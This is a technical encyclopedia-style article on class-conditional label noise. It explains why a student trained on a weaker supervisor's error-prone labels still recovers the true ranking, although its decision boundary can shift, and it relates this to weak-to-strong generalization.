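# Class-conditional label noise and when a student that ignores it still learns the true ranking

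## What class-conditional label noise is and what is claimed about it

Class-conditional label noise is a model of labelling mistakes in the training data for classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into classes. The model assumes that an example's chance of being mislabelled depends on its true class but is otherwise unrelated to the data the program is given about it. Under this assumption and a few milder ones, a program that treats the faulty labels as correct still learns to put examples in the right order, from least to most likely to belong to a class, though it may not learn the right cutoff between classes.

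Class-conditional label noise extends a simpler model that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. It also bears on the more recent puzzle of why strong AI models trained on error-ridden labels from weaker models often outperform the weaker models.

### Clean labels, noisy labels and flip rates

Suppose a small language model, the supervisor, marks answers to mathematics problems right or wrong, and a larger model, the student, learns from those marks to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 post by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on the AI company Anthropic's alignment blog, used a setup like this to judge mathematics and programming answers, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion.

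The student's input X is, in this case, the problem and a proposed answer. The clean label Y is 1 (positive) if the answer is right and 0 (negative) if it is wrong. The noisy label Ỹ is the supervisor's mark. The student sees only X and Ỹ.

Whoever sets the task partly decides which truth Y stands for. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic verifiers that reward language models during training, gives the example of a correct answer that rests on flawed steps. Marking it "right" is accurate if the designer wants correct answers, but an error if the designer wants valid reasoning.

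A supervisor can err in two directions, and each direction has its own flip rate:

- ρ+ = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1), the share of right answers that the supervisor marks wrong;
- ρ− = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0), the share of wrong answers that the supervisor marks right.

(Notation varies. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, attach the plus sign to errors on true positives, as above, while in *Checking the Checkers* ρ+ is the false-positive rate, so the two symbols swap places.)

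Both rates are fractions of the answers that are truly right or truly wrong. They are easy to misread as the fraction of the supervisor's marks that are mistaken, which also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a supervisor with ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1 grades 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. It marks 80 answers right, and 10 of those marks, or one in eight, are mistakes. If the same supervisor grades 20 right answers and 180 wrong ones with the same flip rates, it marks 32 right, and 18 of those marks, more than half, are mistakes.

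The clean class probability, η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), is the chance that an example is positive when the student's input is x. For a fully stated sum it is either 0 or 1, because the input determines whether the example is positive. Values in between arise when the input omits relevant information, as when a student judges a program without the tests that decide whether it passes, or works from a rough numerical summary of an answer instead of the text. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use "noise" only for the further uncertainty that the labelling adds, so an η(x) of 0.6 does not mean that the supervisor made errors.

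The Bayes-optimal classifier calls an example positive when η(x) is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. It still makes mistakes wherever η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, but no other rule that uses the same input makes fewer on average. A student that trains on the supervisor's marks has no direct access to η, but it can estimate the noisy class probability, η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | X = x), which is the chance that the supervisor marks the example positive. Whether the student can safely ignore the noise depends on how η̃ differs from η.

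### Three kinds of noise

Symmetric label noise flips every label with the same probability, q. For example, suppose a clerk copying yes-or-no survey answers into a database hits the wrong key one time in fifty, regardless of the answer. The flip rates from yes to no and from no to yes are then both 0.02.

Class-conditional label noise lets the two rates differ but holds each constant within its class. For example, a disease register might count everyone without a diagnosis as healthy. Some ill people never took the test, so ρ+ is above zero, but the register never records a healthy person as ill, so ρ− is zero. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) treats this setting, a form of learning from positive and unlabelled data, as a special case of class-conditional noise. The register fits that description only if the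 ill people who weren't tested resemble those who were in every feature included in the student's input. If the untested ill people are mostly young and the input includes age, the noise is not class-conditional.

Label noise is instance-dependent when the flip rates vary with the input even among examples of one class. *LaplaceConfidence* (2023) calls constant flip rates unrealistic because an unrecognizable image is more likely to get a wrong label. Menon and colleagues (2016) expect human annotators in general to make more errors on harder examples.

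With more than two classes, the flip rates form a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label the supervisor might give. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls noise symmetric when every wrong label is equally likely, and asymmetric when some wrong labels are more likely than others (for example, when a lynx is labelled "cat" more often than "lorry"). *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses "class-conditional" for noise whose table is the same for every input. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call this "label-dependent" noise in *Label Noise*.

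### The independence condition

What separates class-conditional from instance-dependent noise is a statement about conditional independence. Once the true class is fixed, the student's input carries no further information about whether the label is wrong:

Label noise is class-conditional when the probability of observing the label Ỹ = 1 does not depend on the input X once the true class Y is known, so that P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = y, X = x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = y) for every input x and both classes y.

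Statisticians write this as Ỹ ⊥ X | Y. The noisy labels can still depend on the input through the true label, and they must, or there would be nothing to learn. Every error can have a cause, provided that the cause is independent of X given Y.

X in the formula means the student's input, which may differ from what the supervisor looked at. For example, an automatic marker might compare each final answer with a key but handle fractions badly. It rejects half of the correct answers that contain a fraction and a tenth of the other correct answers, and it treats all wrong answers alike. Half of the correct answers contain a fraction. If the student reads the answers as written, the condition fails, because the flip rate among correct answers is 0.5 for those with a fraction and 0.1 for the rest, and the student can see which answers contain one. If someone converts every fraction to a decimal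 before the student reads the answers, and nothing else in the text reveals which ones used to be fractions, the student faces a single flip rate of 0.3 among correct answers. The condition then holds, even though the marker and its marks are the same. So whether a supervisor's errors are class-conditional also depends on which student learns from them and what input that student gets.

### Ranking, boundary and probabilities

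A student trained on noisy labels might recover the probabilities η(x), the decision boundary, or the true ranking. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to the other, which for the best possible classifier is where η(x) crosses 1/2. The true ranking is the order of examples by η(x).

A student with the right probabilities also has the right boundary and the right ranking, but getting the boundary or the ranking right doesn't guarantee the other two. Suppose three answers have clean class probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A student that scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 has the ranking right but every probability wrong, and with a cutoff of 1/2 it rejects two answers that are probably correct. A student that scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6 puts all three on the correct side of the cutoff but has the last two in the wrong order.

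*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* states that any strictly increasing transformation of η yields an optimal ranking, so a student can get the probabilities wrong and still rank optimally if it preserves their order. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) uses the complement, the probability that the positive scores lower, with ties broken by a coin flip. Even the true ranking can have an AUC below 1, because the student cannot distinguish some right answers from wrong ones.

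A ranking is enough for some jobs, such as picking the best of ten drafts or choosing which answers a person should check first. Deciding whether the best draft is good enough to use requires more than a ranking.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found that a strong pretrained model (the student), fine-tuned on labels from a weaker model (the supervisor), consistently performed better than the supervisor. They called this effect weak-to-strong generalization, in a paper of the same name. It is surprising because the student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. In their experiments, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. The ceiling was the performance of the same large model trained on correct labels. They measured performance gap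 recovered, the fraction of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, it is 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% with an extra loss term that encourages confident predictions, but results were much poorer on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model. Recent methods have recovered more of the gap, at least in small experiments. Wen and colleagues had a team of AI agents work on the problem, and the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap on a chat-preference task, compared with 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. One of the agents' best ideas then gave no clear gain on a production-scale model.

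Class-conditional noise is one possible explanation for such gains. If a student cannot predict the supervisor's errors from its own input, it has no pattern to imitate, and the errors average out over many examples. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a related account in which the gains appear when the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. In both accounts, the pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. This agrees with evidence cited in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) that the gains depend on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

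### The argument in full

The claim about rankings rests on five premises.

1. Given the truth, the supervisor's errors are independent of the student's input.
2. The flip rates sum to less than one: ρ+ + ρ− < 1.
3. The training loss rewards accurate probabilities. Its expected value is lowest when the student outputs the true probability of the label it trains on, as with log loss or squared loss. Such a loss is called proper.
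4. The student is flexible enough to represent those probabilities and has enough data to learn them.
5. The goal is a ranking.

The conclusion is that a noise-blind student, which trains on the noisy labels as if they were correct, recovers the true ranking.

The closest published argument is in a 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues, who prove for a wider family of corruptions that the noisy class probability is a strictly increasing function of the clean one. They present this result as a justification for treating corrupted samples as if they were clean, which might otherwise seem a mere heuristic. The decision boundary, however, can move. Natarajan and colleagues show that whenever the flip rates are unequal, the best classifier for the noisy labels cuts η(x) at a different threshold from the best classifier for the clean labels.

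The requirement that the flip rates sum to less than one means only that the supervisor must be more likely to mark a right answer right than to mark a wrong answer right. A supervisor that rejects 60% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones still meets this requirement, since 0.6 + 0.2 is below one. A supervisor that marks everything right has ρ+ = 0 and ρ− = 1, and its marks carry no information. If the sum is above one, a student that takes the marks at face value learns the ranking in reverse. The difference 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, which statisticians call Youden's index, also appears in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and a verifier rewards them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it scales the training signal that an unreliable verifier provides. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models faulty rewards with the same pair of error rates. The premises about the loss and the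 data would need restating for that kind of training, because the learner's own behaviour determines which examples it sees.

The "true ranking" in the conclusion is the ranking by η(x), which depends on what the student sees as input. A student that reads only the final line of a proof can at best rank proofs by how likely they are to be correct given that line. But the argument does not limit the student to the supervisor's accuracy. Given enough marks that are right 70% of the time, a student can learn a ranking much better than the marks themselves.

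The five premises are sufficient but not necessary. In 2016, Menon and colleagues proved that certain kinds of instance-dependent noise also preserve the ranking.

Whoever trains the student controls most of the premises. That person chooses the loss, the model and the goal, can often collect more data, and can estimate the flip rates by checking a sample of the supervisor's labels. Whether the errors are independent depends instead on how the supervisor goes wrong and what information the student has. A large model that reads the same text as its supervisor will often be able to detect what caused the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues do not assume independence in their own experiments. They describe the errors in their weak labels as instance-dependent and much harder to address than uniform noise.

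## Equal flip rates: Angluin and Laird's result

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that when both flip rates equal q, for any q below one half, a student can learn the correct rule by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The student doesn't need to work out which labels are wrong, but it does need more examples than it would with clean labels. For some kinds of rule, no known method finds the one with the fewest disagreements in a reasonable time.

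### The customs official

Angluin and Laird's running example is a new customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period, staff search every traveller thoroughly, and the official compares the results with visible attributes such as hairstyle and nervousness, then chooses a yes-or-no rule. They assume that the attributes separate smugglers from everyone else exactly, so η(x) is always 0 or 1, and that the correct rule is one of the official's N candidates.

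No finite training period can guarantee a perfect rule, because the official might meet an unrepresentative series of travellers. So the goal is the one Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, now known as "probably approximately correct" learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule should have an error of at most ε. The error is the share of travellers the rule gets wrong when they arrive in the same mix as during training. An official who can tolerate mistakes on 20% of travellers, and who wants to be 98% sure of getting such a rule from one training period, would set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

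If the labels are correct, the official can collect m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples and pick any rule that fits all of them. A rule with an error above ε fits m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The list has at most N such rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is below δ. But a single wrong label can make this method fail, since there may then be no rule that fits every example.

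In Angluin and Laird's noise process, each traveller's search result is reversed with probability q, independently of everything else. Sometimes the staff overlook a smuggler's stash, and sometimes they find someone else's contraband in an innocent traveller's suitcase. Because both flip rates equal q, keeping q below 1/2 is the same as keeping their sum below one. The noise affects only the label, and Angluin and Laird's result would not apply if a bad connection also garbled the description of the traveller.

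### Why the true rule disagrees least

Take a rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with the recorded label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability d(1 − q), or when the rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − d)q. Its total rate of disagreement is therefore

d(1 − q) + (1 − d)q = q + d(1 − 2q).

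Because q is below 1/2, a rule's rate of disagreement with the noisy labels rises with d. If q is 0.3, the true rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, a rule that is wrong about a tenth of travellers disagrees with 34%, and a rule that is wrong about half of them disagrees with 50%. The noise multiplies every difference between rules by 1 − 2q, here 0.4. Since this factor is positive, the rules stay in the same order.

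The independence condition does its work in the multiplication. The probability of "rule wrong, label right" is d times 1 − q only if labels are as reliable where the rule errs as they are elsewhere. (Angluin and Laird themselves give a two-input example in which the error rate varies with the input and a false rule wins, even though fewer than half the labels are wrong.)

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that the formula puts all the candidate rules in their true order, even if none of them is correct. The formula also holds when η(x) lies between 0 and 1, provided that d is the rule's error rate against the clean labels. So under symmetric noise, the rule with the fewest errors on noisy labels also has, in the long run, the fewest errors on clean labels. This result concerns the decision boundary and is stronger in that respect than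 the claim about rankings, but it requires equal flip rates and preserves the order of rules rather than of examples.

### How many examples it takes

The student sees only a sample, in which a bad rule might get lucky. The true rule and any rule with an error of ε or more differ by at least ε(1 − 2q) in their long-run disagreement rates. If every rule's rate in the sample is within half that distance of its long-run rate, no bad rule can come out ahead. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray, puts the chance of a larger deviation for any one rule at no more than 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2q)²/2). Requiring this to be at most δ/N gives the bound, which Diochnos states and proves in this form:

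m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2q_b)²).

Here q_b is an upper bound on q that the student knows in advance and uses only to decide how many examples to collect. The student then counts disagreements as if every label were correct, so it is fully noise-blind.

For 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, clean labels require about 100 examples. The bound for noisy labels is about 13,000 if q_b is 0.3 and 53,000 if q_b is 0.4. Only part of that increase is due to the noise, since the same formula still gives about 2,100 when q_b is zero. This is because the proof estimates every rule's disagreement rate to a fixed precision, which puts ε² in the denominator where the clean-label bound has ε. Laird's 1987 doctoral dissertation had already given a better bound that, like the clean-label one, grows only as 1/ε. The steep rise as q_b nears 1/2 is harder to avoid, for the same reason that it takes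 thousands of tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one.

Adding candidate rules raises the bound comparatively little. Going from a thousand rules to a million raises it from 13,000 to 22,000 examples at q_b = 0.3. Infinite families of rules are also learnable if their Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is finite, meaning there is a limit to how many inputs the rules can label in every possible combination. Laird showed that the families learnable from a finite number of examples are the same with this noise as without it.

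### Estimating the noise from the best rule

The student does not need to know q_b. The true rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of exactly q, and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the student can use the lowest disagreement rate on the list as an estimate of q.

Angluin and Laird turn this into a search. The student guesses that q is below 1/4, draws a batch of examples and finds the lowest disagreement rate among the rules. If that rate is below the guess by a safe margin, the student stops and uses the guess as q_b. Otherwise it raises the guess to 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 and drawing a larger batch each time. If q is 0.3, the search will very probably stop at 3/8 or 7/16.

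A looser guess means the student needs more examples. In the example above, a student needs 34,000 examples with a q_b of 3/8 and 136,000 with a q_b of 7/16, compared with 13,000 for a student who knows that q is at most 0.3. Diochnos shows that, when the search succeeds, the final guess is at least a quarter as far from 1/2 as q is, which limits the increase to a factor of 16.

All this depends on the correct rule being on the list. If q is 0.2 and the best available rule is wrong about 10% of travellers, the lowest disagreement rate is 0.26. We can't tell from the count that 0.06 of this comes from the rule rather than the labels.

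### When the best rule is hard to find

So far the student has tried every rule. With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^n rules of the form "a smuggler has all of these attributes", one for each subset, and at n = 100 no computer can check them all. Angluin and Laird show that even for these simple conjunctions there is probably no shortcut that always works, because deciding whether some conjunction has at most c disagreements with a given sample is NP-complete. A fast method for this problem would yield fast methods for thousands of others for which none is known. Whether such methods exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

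The proof translates another hard problem into a set of labelled examples. Given a street map with n junctions, the problem is to choose as few junctions as possible so that every street has a chosen junction at one end. Each junction gets its own attribute and one positive example that lacks only that attribute. Each street gets n + 1 identical negative examples that lack only the attributes of its two ends. A conjunction that accepts a street's examples has at least n + 1 disagreements, while one that requires every attribute has only n. The best conjunction must therefore reject every street example, which means requiring the attribute of at least one end of each street. Each attribute it requires makes it wrongly reject one junction example, so the conjunction with the fewest disagreements requires the attributes of the smallest set of junctions that solves the street problem.

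This result doesn't rule out learning conjunctions by other means, and the sample in the proof is contrived. Angluin and Laird also give a fast method for learning a larger family, the k-CNF formulas, which join clauses with "and". Each clause joins at most k conditions with "or". An example with k = 2 is "nervous, and either travelling alone or on a one-way ticket".

Their method tests each clause by looking only at the travellers who fail it. If the clause belongs to the true rule, none of those travellers is a smuggler, so a fraction q of them are recorded as smugglers by mistake. If a fraction s of them really are smugglers, the recorded fraction is q + s(1 − 2q), by the same arithmetic as before. Suppose q is 0.1. Among calm travellers, 10% are recorded as smugglers, which fits "nervous" being part of the rule. Among travellers without a large bag, 34% are recorded as smugglers, which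 means that 30% really are, and a rule that required a large bag would miss them all.

The method drops clauses whose figure is clearly above its estimate of q and keeps the others. Clauses that hardly anyone fails make little difference, so the method may keep or drop them. With 20 attributes and k = 2, there are at most 1,681 clauses to test. The resulting formula has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It may not have the fewest possible disagreements, so the method does not solve the NP-complete problem.

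### Learning from statistics

The standard way to learn a conjunction from clean labels is to start with every possible condition and strike out any that a positive example violates. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* shows that this can fail badly when labels can be wrong. If one traveller with none of the attributes is mistakenly recorded as a smuggler, the method strikes out every condition that requires an attribute to be present. The clause-by-clause method avoids this problem because it acts on percentages from a large sample, never on a single case.

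Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, turned that difference into a general theorem. In the statistical query model, the student can only ask what fraction of examples have some property, such as "has no large bag and is a smuggler", and cannot look at individual examples. Each answer is accurate to within a tolerance the student chooses. Kearns proved that if a student can learn a family of rules efficiently this way, it can also learn them efficiently from examples with symmetric label noise.

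The proof shows how to answer such queries from noisy data. For the query above, the label matters only for travellers without a large bag. If half of all travellers have no large bag, and 34% of them are recorded as smugglers, then with q = 0.1 the true share of smugglers among them is (0.34 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.3, and the answer to the query is 0.15. When q is unknown, the student repeats the procedure for closely spaced guesses of q and keeps the best resulting rule. This student corrects each statistic for q, so it is not noise-blind, unlike the student who counts disagreements.

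Almost every family of rules known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels, with the notable exception of parity, turned out to be learnable from statistical queries, and therefore from noisy labels.

### Parity

A parity rule labels an input positive if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of its bits are 1. With clean labels, each example gives a linear equation about which bits are in the subset, and a student with slightly more than n examples can solve for them by elimination. But elimination adds equations together, which compounds the errors when labels are noisy. If q is 0.1, the sum of 20 equations is correct only 50.6% of the time.

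For parity rules on 100 bits, about 91,000 examples provide enough information at q_b = 0.3, with ε and δ as before, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, which is 2^100. Finding the true rule is still hard. When the inputs are uniformly random, any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of them, so at q = 0.3 the true rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and every other rule with 50%. A rule that has 99 of the 100 bits right therefore disagrees with as many labels as a wrong rule chosen at random, so counting disagreements can't guide a search toward the true rule. Kearns proved that no efficient student can learn parity from statistical queries.

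Methods that use individual examples do somewhat better than trying all 2^n rules. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that needs 2^O(n/log n) examples and a similar amount of time. A later algorithm by Lyubashevsky needs only slightly more than n examples (n^(1+γ), for any small constant γ) but takes longer, 2^O(n/log log n). Both are still far from practical for large n. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that the problem remains hard at error rates as low as 1/√n, which is one wrong label in a hundred for inputs of 10,000 bits.

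Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on this conjecture, but nobody has proved it. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) finds that existing attempts to derive the problem's difficulty from that of better-understood decoding problems fall well short of what public-key encryption would need. In November 2026 Diochnos still listed efficient learning of noisy parity as a central open problem. Angluin and Laird ended their paper by asking whether any family of rules is easy to learn without noise but infeasible to learn with a reasonable amount of it. Parity is the obvious candidate for such a family.

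### Malicious errors

Angluin and Laird's result allows error rates up to one half only if the errors are random. Valiant had studied a harsher model in 1985, in which an adversary controls each example with probability β and can replace it with any input and any label. In the customs example, a gang could spoil the official's training by sometimes sending its members through empty-handed or planting contraband on carefully chosen strangers.

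The true rule now disagrees with at most a fraction β of the examples, since it fits all the unaltered ones. A rule with error ε disagrees with at least a fraction ε(1 − β), even if the adversary makes every substituted example fit it. The official can tell the two rules apart when β < ε(1 − β), or equivalently β < ε/(1 + ε). This limit is about 9% for ε = 0.1 and just under 1% for ε = 0.01, so the official can tolerate fewer substituted examples when the rule has to be more accurate.

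Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no other strategy can beat this limit. In Diochnos's version of their argument, a fraction ε of travellers belong to one type, and the adversary uses every opportunity to present a traveller of that type with the wrong label. When β reaches ε/(1 + ε), the official sees this type labelled "smuggler" and "innocent" equally often. No amount of data will then settle which label is right, and a wrong guess means an error of ε.

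The adversary's control over which examples are corrupted matters more here than its malice. Robert Sloan studied a weaker adversary that cannot change the inputs and may flip a label only when a coin toss allows it. Against this adversary, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels works at any rate below one half, with the same sample size as for random noise. If the adversary flips every label it can, the result is exactly Angluin and Laird's noise. Each time it chooses not to flip, the true rule has one fewer disagreement, and no other rule's count can fall by more than one. The argument requires the true rule to be on the list.

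If the adversary can instead see the finished sample and choose which labels to flip, the protection disappears, because it can concentrate its flips on one part of the input space until wrong labels outnumber right ones there. Diochnos constructs a case in which flipping slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces the student to an error of at least ε, so flipping slightly more than 5% of the labels forces an error of at least 10%.

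## Why the ranking survives and the decision boundary may not

Angluin and Laird assumed equal flip rates, which preserve both the ranking and the decision boundary. Most supervisors make one kind of mistake more often than the other. With unequal rates, the noisy class probability η̃(x) is still an increasing linear function of the clean probability η(x), so examples keep their order. But η̃ no longer crosses one half where η does, so a student that uses a cutoff of one half can misclassify examples that it ranks perfectly.

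### From the clean probability to the noisy one

A supervisor can mark an example with input x positive in two ways. Either the example is positive and the mark is right, or the example is negative and the mark is wrong. The chance of a positive mark is the sum of the two:

η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = 1, Y = 1 | X = x) + P(Ỹ = 1, Y = 0 | X = x).

Each term is the probability of the class multiplied by the probability of a positive mark given that class:

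η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, X = x) · η(x) + P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, X = x) · (1 − η(x)).

So far this uses only the ordinary rules of probability, and it holds for every kind of label noise. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) starts from this line and lets both flip rates vary with the input.

Independence comes in at the next step. If the marks depend on the class alone, x drops out of the two conditional probabilities, which become 1 − ρ+ and ρ−:

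η̃(x) = (1 − ρ+) · η(x) + ρ− · (1 − η(x)).

Collecting the terms in η(x) gives

**η̃(x) = ρ− + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) · η(x).**

Natarajan and colleagues take the same steps in their proof of Lemma 7. Independence matters because it makes the noisy probability the same linear function of the clean probability for every input. Suppose two answers have clean probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and the supervisor never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 10% of right answers that look like the first and 40% of those that look like the second, the noisy probabilities are 0.54 and 0.42, which reverses their order.

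With a single line, the difference between any two examples is

η̃(x) − η̃(x′) = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) · (η(x) − η(x′)).

The noise multiplies the difference between any two examples' clean probabilities by the same number, Youden's index (J). If J is positive, the example with the higher clean probability also has the higher noisy probability, and tied examples stay tied.

The line also narrows the range of the student's outputs. An example that is certainly negative gets η̃ = ρ−, one that is certainly positive gets 1 − ρ+, and everything else falls in between. If ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0.1, a perfectly trained student never gives a probability below 0.1 or above 0.6. For a certain positive, 0.6 is the correct probability that the supervisor marks it positive, since the supervisor rejects 40% of true positives, but it is far below the true probability of 1.

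### When the rates sum to one or more

When ρ+ + ρ− = 1, the line is flat, so every input has the same η̃ and no amount of data can recover the ranking. When the sum exceeds 1, the line slopes downward. With ρ+ = 0.7 and ρ− = 0.5, for example, an input with η = 0.9 gets a noisy probability of 0.32 and one with η = 0.3 gets 0.44, so the student ranks them backwards.

The student can't tell from the noisy labels whether the line slopes up or down. If a supervisor has flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, swapping the names of the two true classes while keeping the supervisor's labels the same changes the rates to 0.9 and 0.6. The student sees identical data in both cases, so the premise that the rates sum to less than one has to come from outside the noisy labels, for example from a few answers that someone has checked carefully.

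The same threshold appears in reinforcement learning. *Rate or Fate?* trained a language model with three billion parameters to write Python programs, using rewards corrupted at chosen rates. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose during training when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. *Checking the Checkers* explains that J scales the training signal because the expected reward has the same linear form as η̃, and comparing each program's reward with the average for its group cancels the constant. In a training run of limited length, the type of error also matters. At J = 0.3, the model's final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of incorrect ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

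### How far the boundary moves

A noise-blind student calls an example positive when η̃(x) is above 1/2. Substituting the formula for η̃ and solving for η(x) gives the cut that the student is really making:

η(x) > (1/2 − ρ−) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

This is the content of Natarajan and colleagues' Lemma 7. For ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the student calls an example positive only if it is more than 80% likely to be positive. Three examples show the effect:

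| Clean probability η | Noisy probability η̃ | Best call | Call with η̃ cut at 0.5 | Call with η̃ cut at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | positive | positive | positive |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | positive | negative | positive |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | negative | negative | negative |

The student still ranks the three kinds of example correctly, but it predicts the less likely label for the middle one, so it is wrong on 70% of those examples instead of 30%. If the three kinds are equally common, its overall error rate rises from 23% to 37%. More data won't help, because the student has already learned η̃ exactly.

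The cut on η lies (ρ+ − ρ−)/(2J) above one half. A supervisor that mostly misses positives therefore produces a student that is too reluctant to call anything positive, and a supervisor that mostly accepts negatives produces the opposite. Because J is in the denominator, a given difference between the rates does more damage when there is more noise overall:

| ρ+ | ρ− | Range of η̃ | Cutting η̃ at 0.5 cuts η at | Cut on η̃ that restores the boundary |
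|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | no cut: all negative | 0.3 |

The last row shows the supervisor from earlier, which rejects 60% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Its student ranks the answers perfectly but classifies every one as wrong.

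The boundary survives in two simple cases. In the first, the flip rates are equal, and the formula gives (1/2 − q)/(1 − 2q) = 1/2. In the second, the input fixes the class, as in checking a fully stated sum, and both rates are below one half. Every η is then 0 or 1, so the noisy probabilities are either ρ− or 1 − ρ+, which lie on the correct sides of one half. In other cases, decisions change only for examples that fall between the old cut and the new one. With flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the cut moves from 0.5 to 0.8, so no decisions change if every η is either below 0.2 or above 0.9. Cannings and colleagues prove an exact, input-by-input version of this condition, which is hardest to satisfy where η is close to 1/2 or the two rates sum to nearly one.

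Someone who knows the flip rates can correct the decision boundary after training by thresholding η̃ at (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2, its value when η = 1/2. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) also trains on the noisy labels first and corrects the estimated probabilities at prediction time. Other methods build the correction into the training loss. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting telescope signals, states that "the only difficulty lies in finding the decision threshold", since the scores can be learned directly from the noisy labels.

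All of this applies to a student that has learned η̃ exactly. A student whose model is too simple can do much worse, even when the flip rates are equal. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes a three-point example of this by Long and Servedio.

### Why noisy labels alone do not fix the boundary

Suppose a fifth of all examples are truly positive, the supervisor marks a fifth of them positive, and a well-trained student's probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.6. These facts fit two quite different situations. The supervisor might be perfect and the task hard, so that no example is ever more than 60% likely to be positive. Or the task might include clear-cut examples of both classes, and the supervisor might have flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1. (It would then mark 60% of the positives and 10% of the negatives as positive, which is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 of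 all examples.)

The best threshold on the student's output is 0.5 in the first situation and 0.35 in the second. An example with an output of 0.45 should therefore be classified as negative in the first, where its clean probability is 0.45, and positive in the second, where it is 0.7. The ranking is the same in both. The noisy labels therefore determine the order of the examples but not the decision boundary, even if the true proportion of positives is known.

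*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) studies class-conditional noise when the flip rates are unknown but the true share of each class is known. It proves that the best classifier for the clean labels is then determined only when there are two classes and they are equally common.

The exception is easy to see from the formula for η̃. Let π be the share of examples that are truly positive and π̃ the share that the supervisor marks positive. Averaging the line over all inputs gives π̃ = ρ− + Jπ. The cut that restores the boundary is ρ− + J/2, which can be rewritten as

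π̃ + J(1/2 − π).

If π is 1/2, the last term vanishes and the right cut is π̃, which can be found by counting labels. In the example with flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1 and equal classes, the supervisor marks 35% of examples positive, and 0.35 is the cut that corrected the boundary in the first table. For any other π, the cut depends on J.

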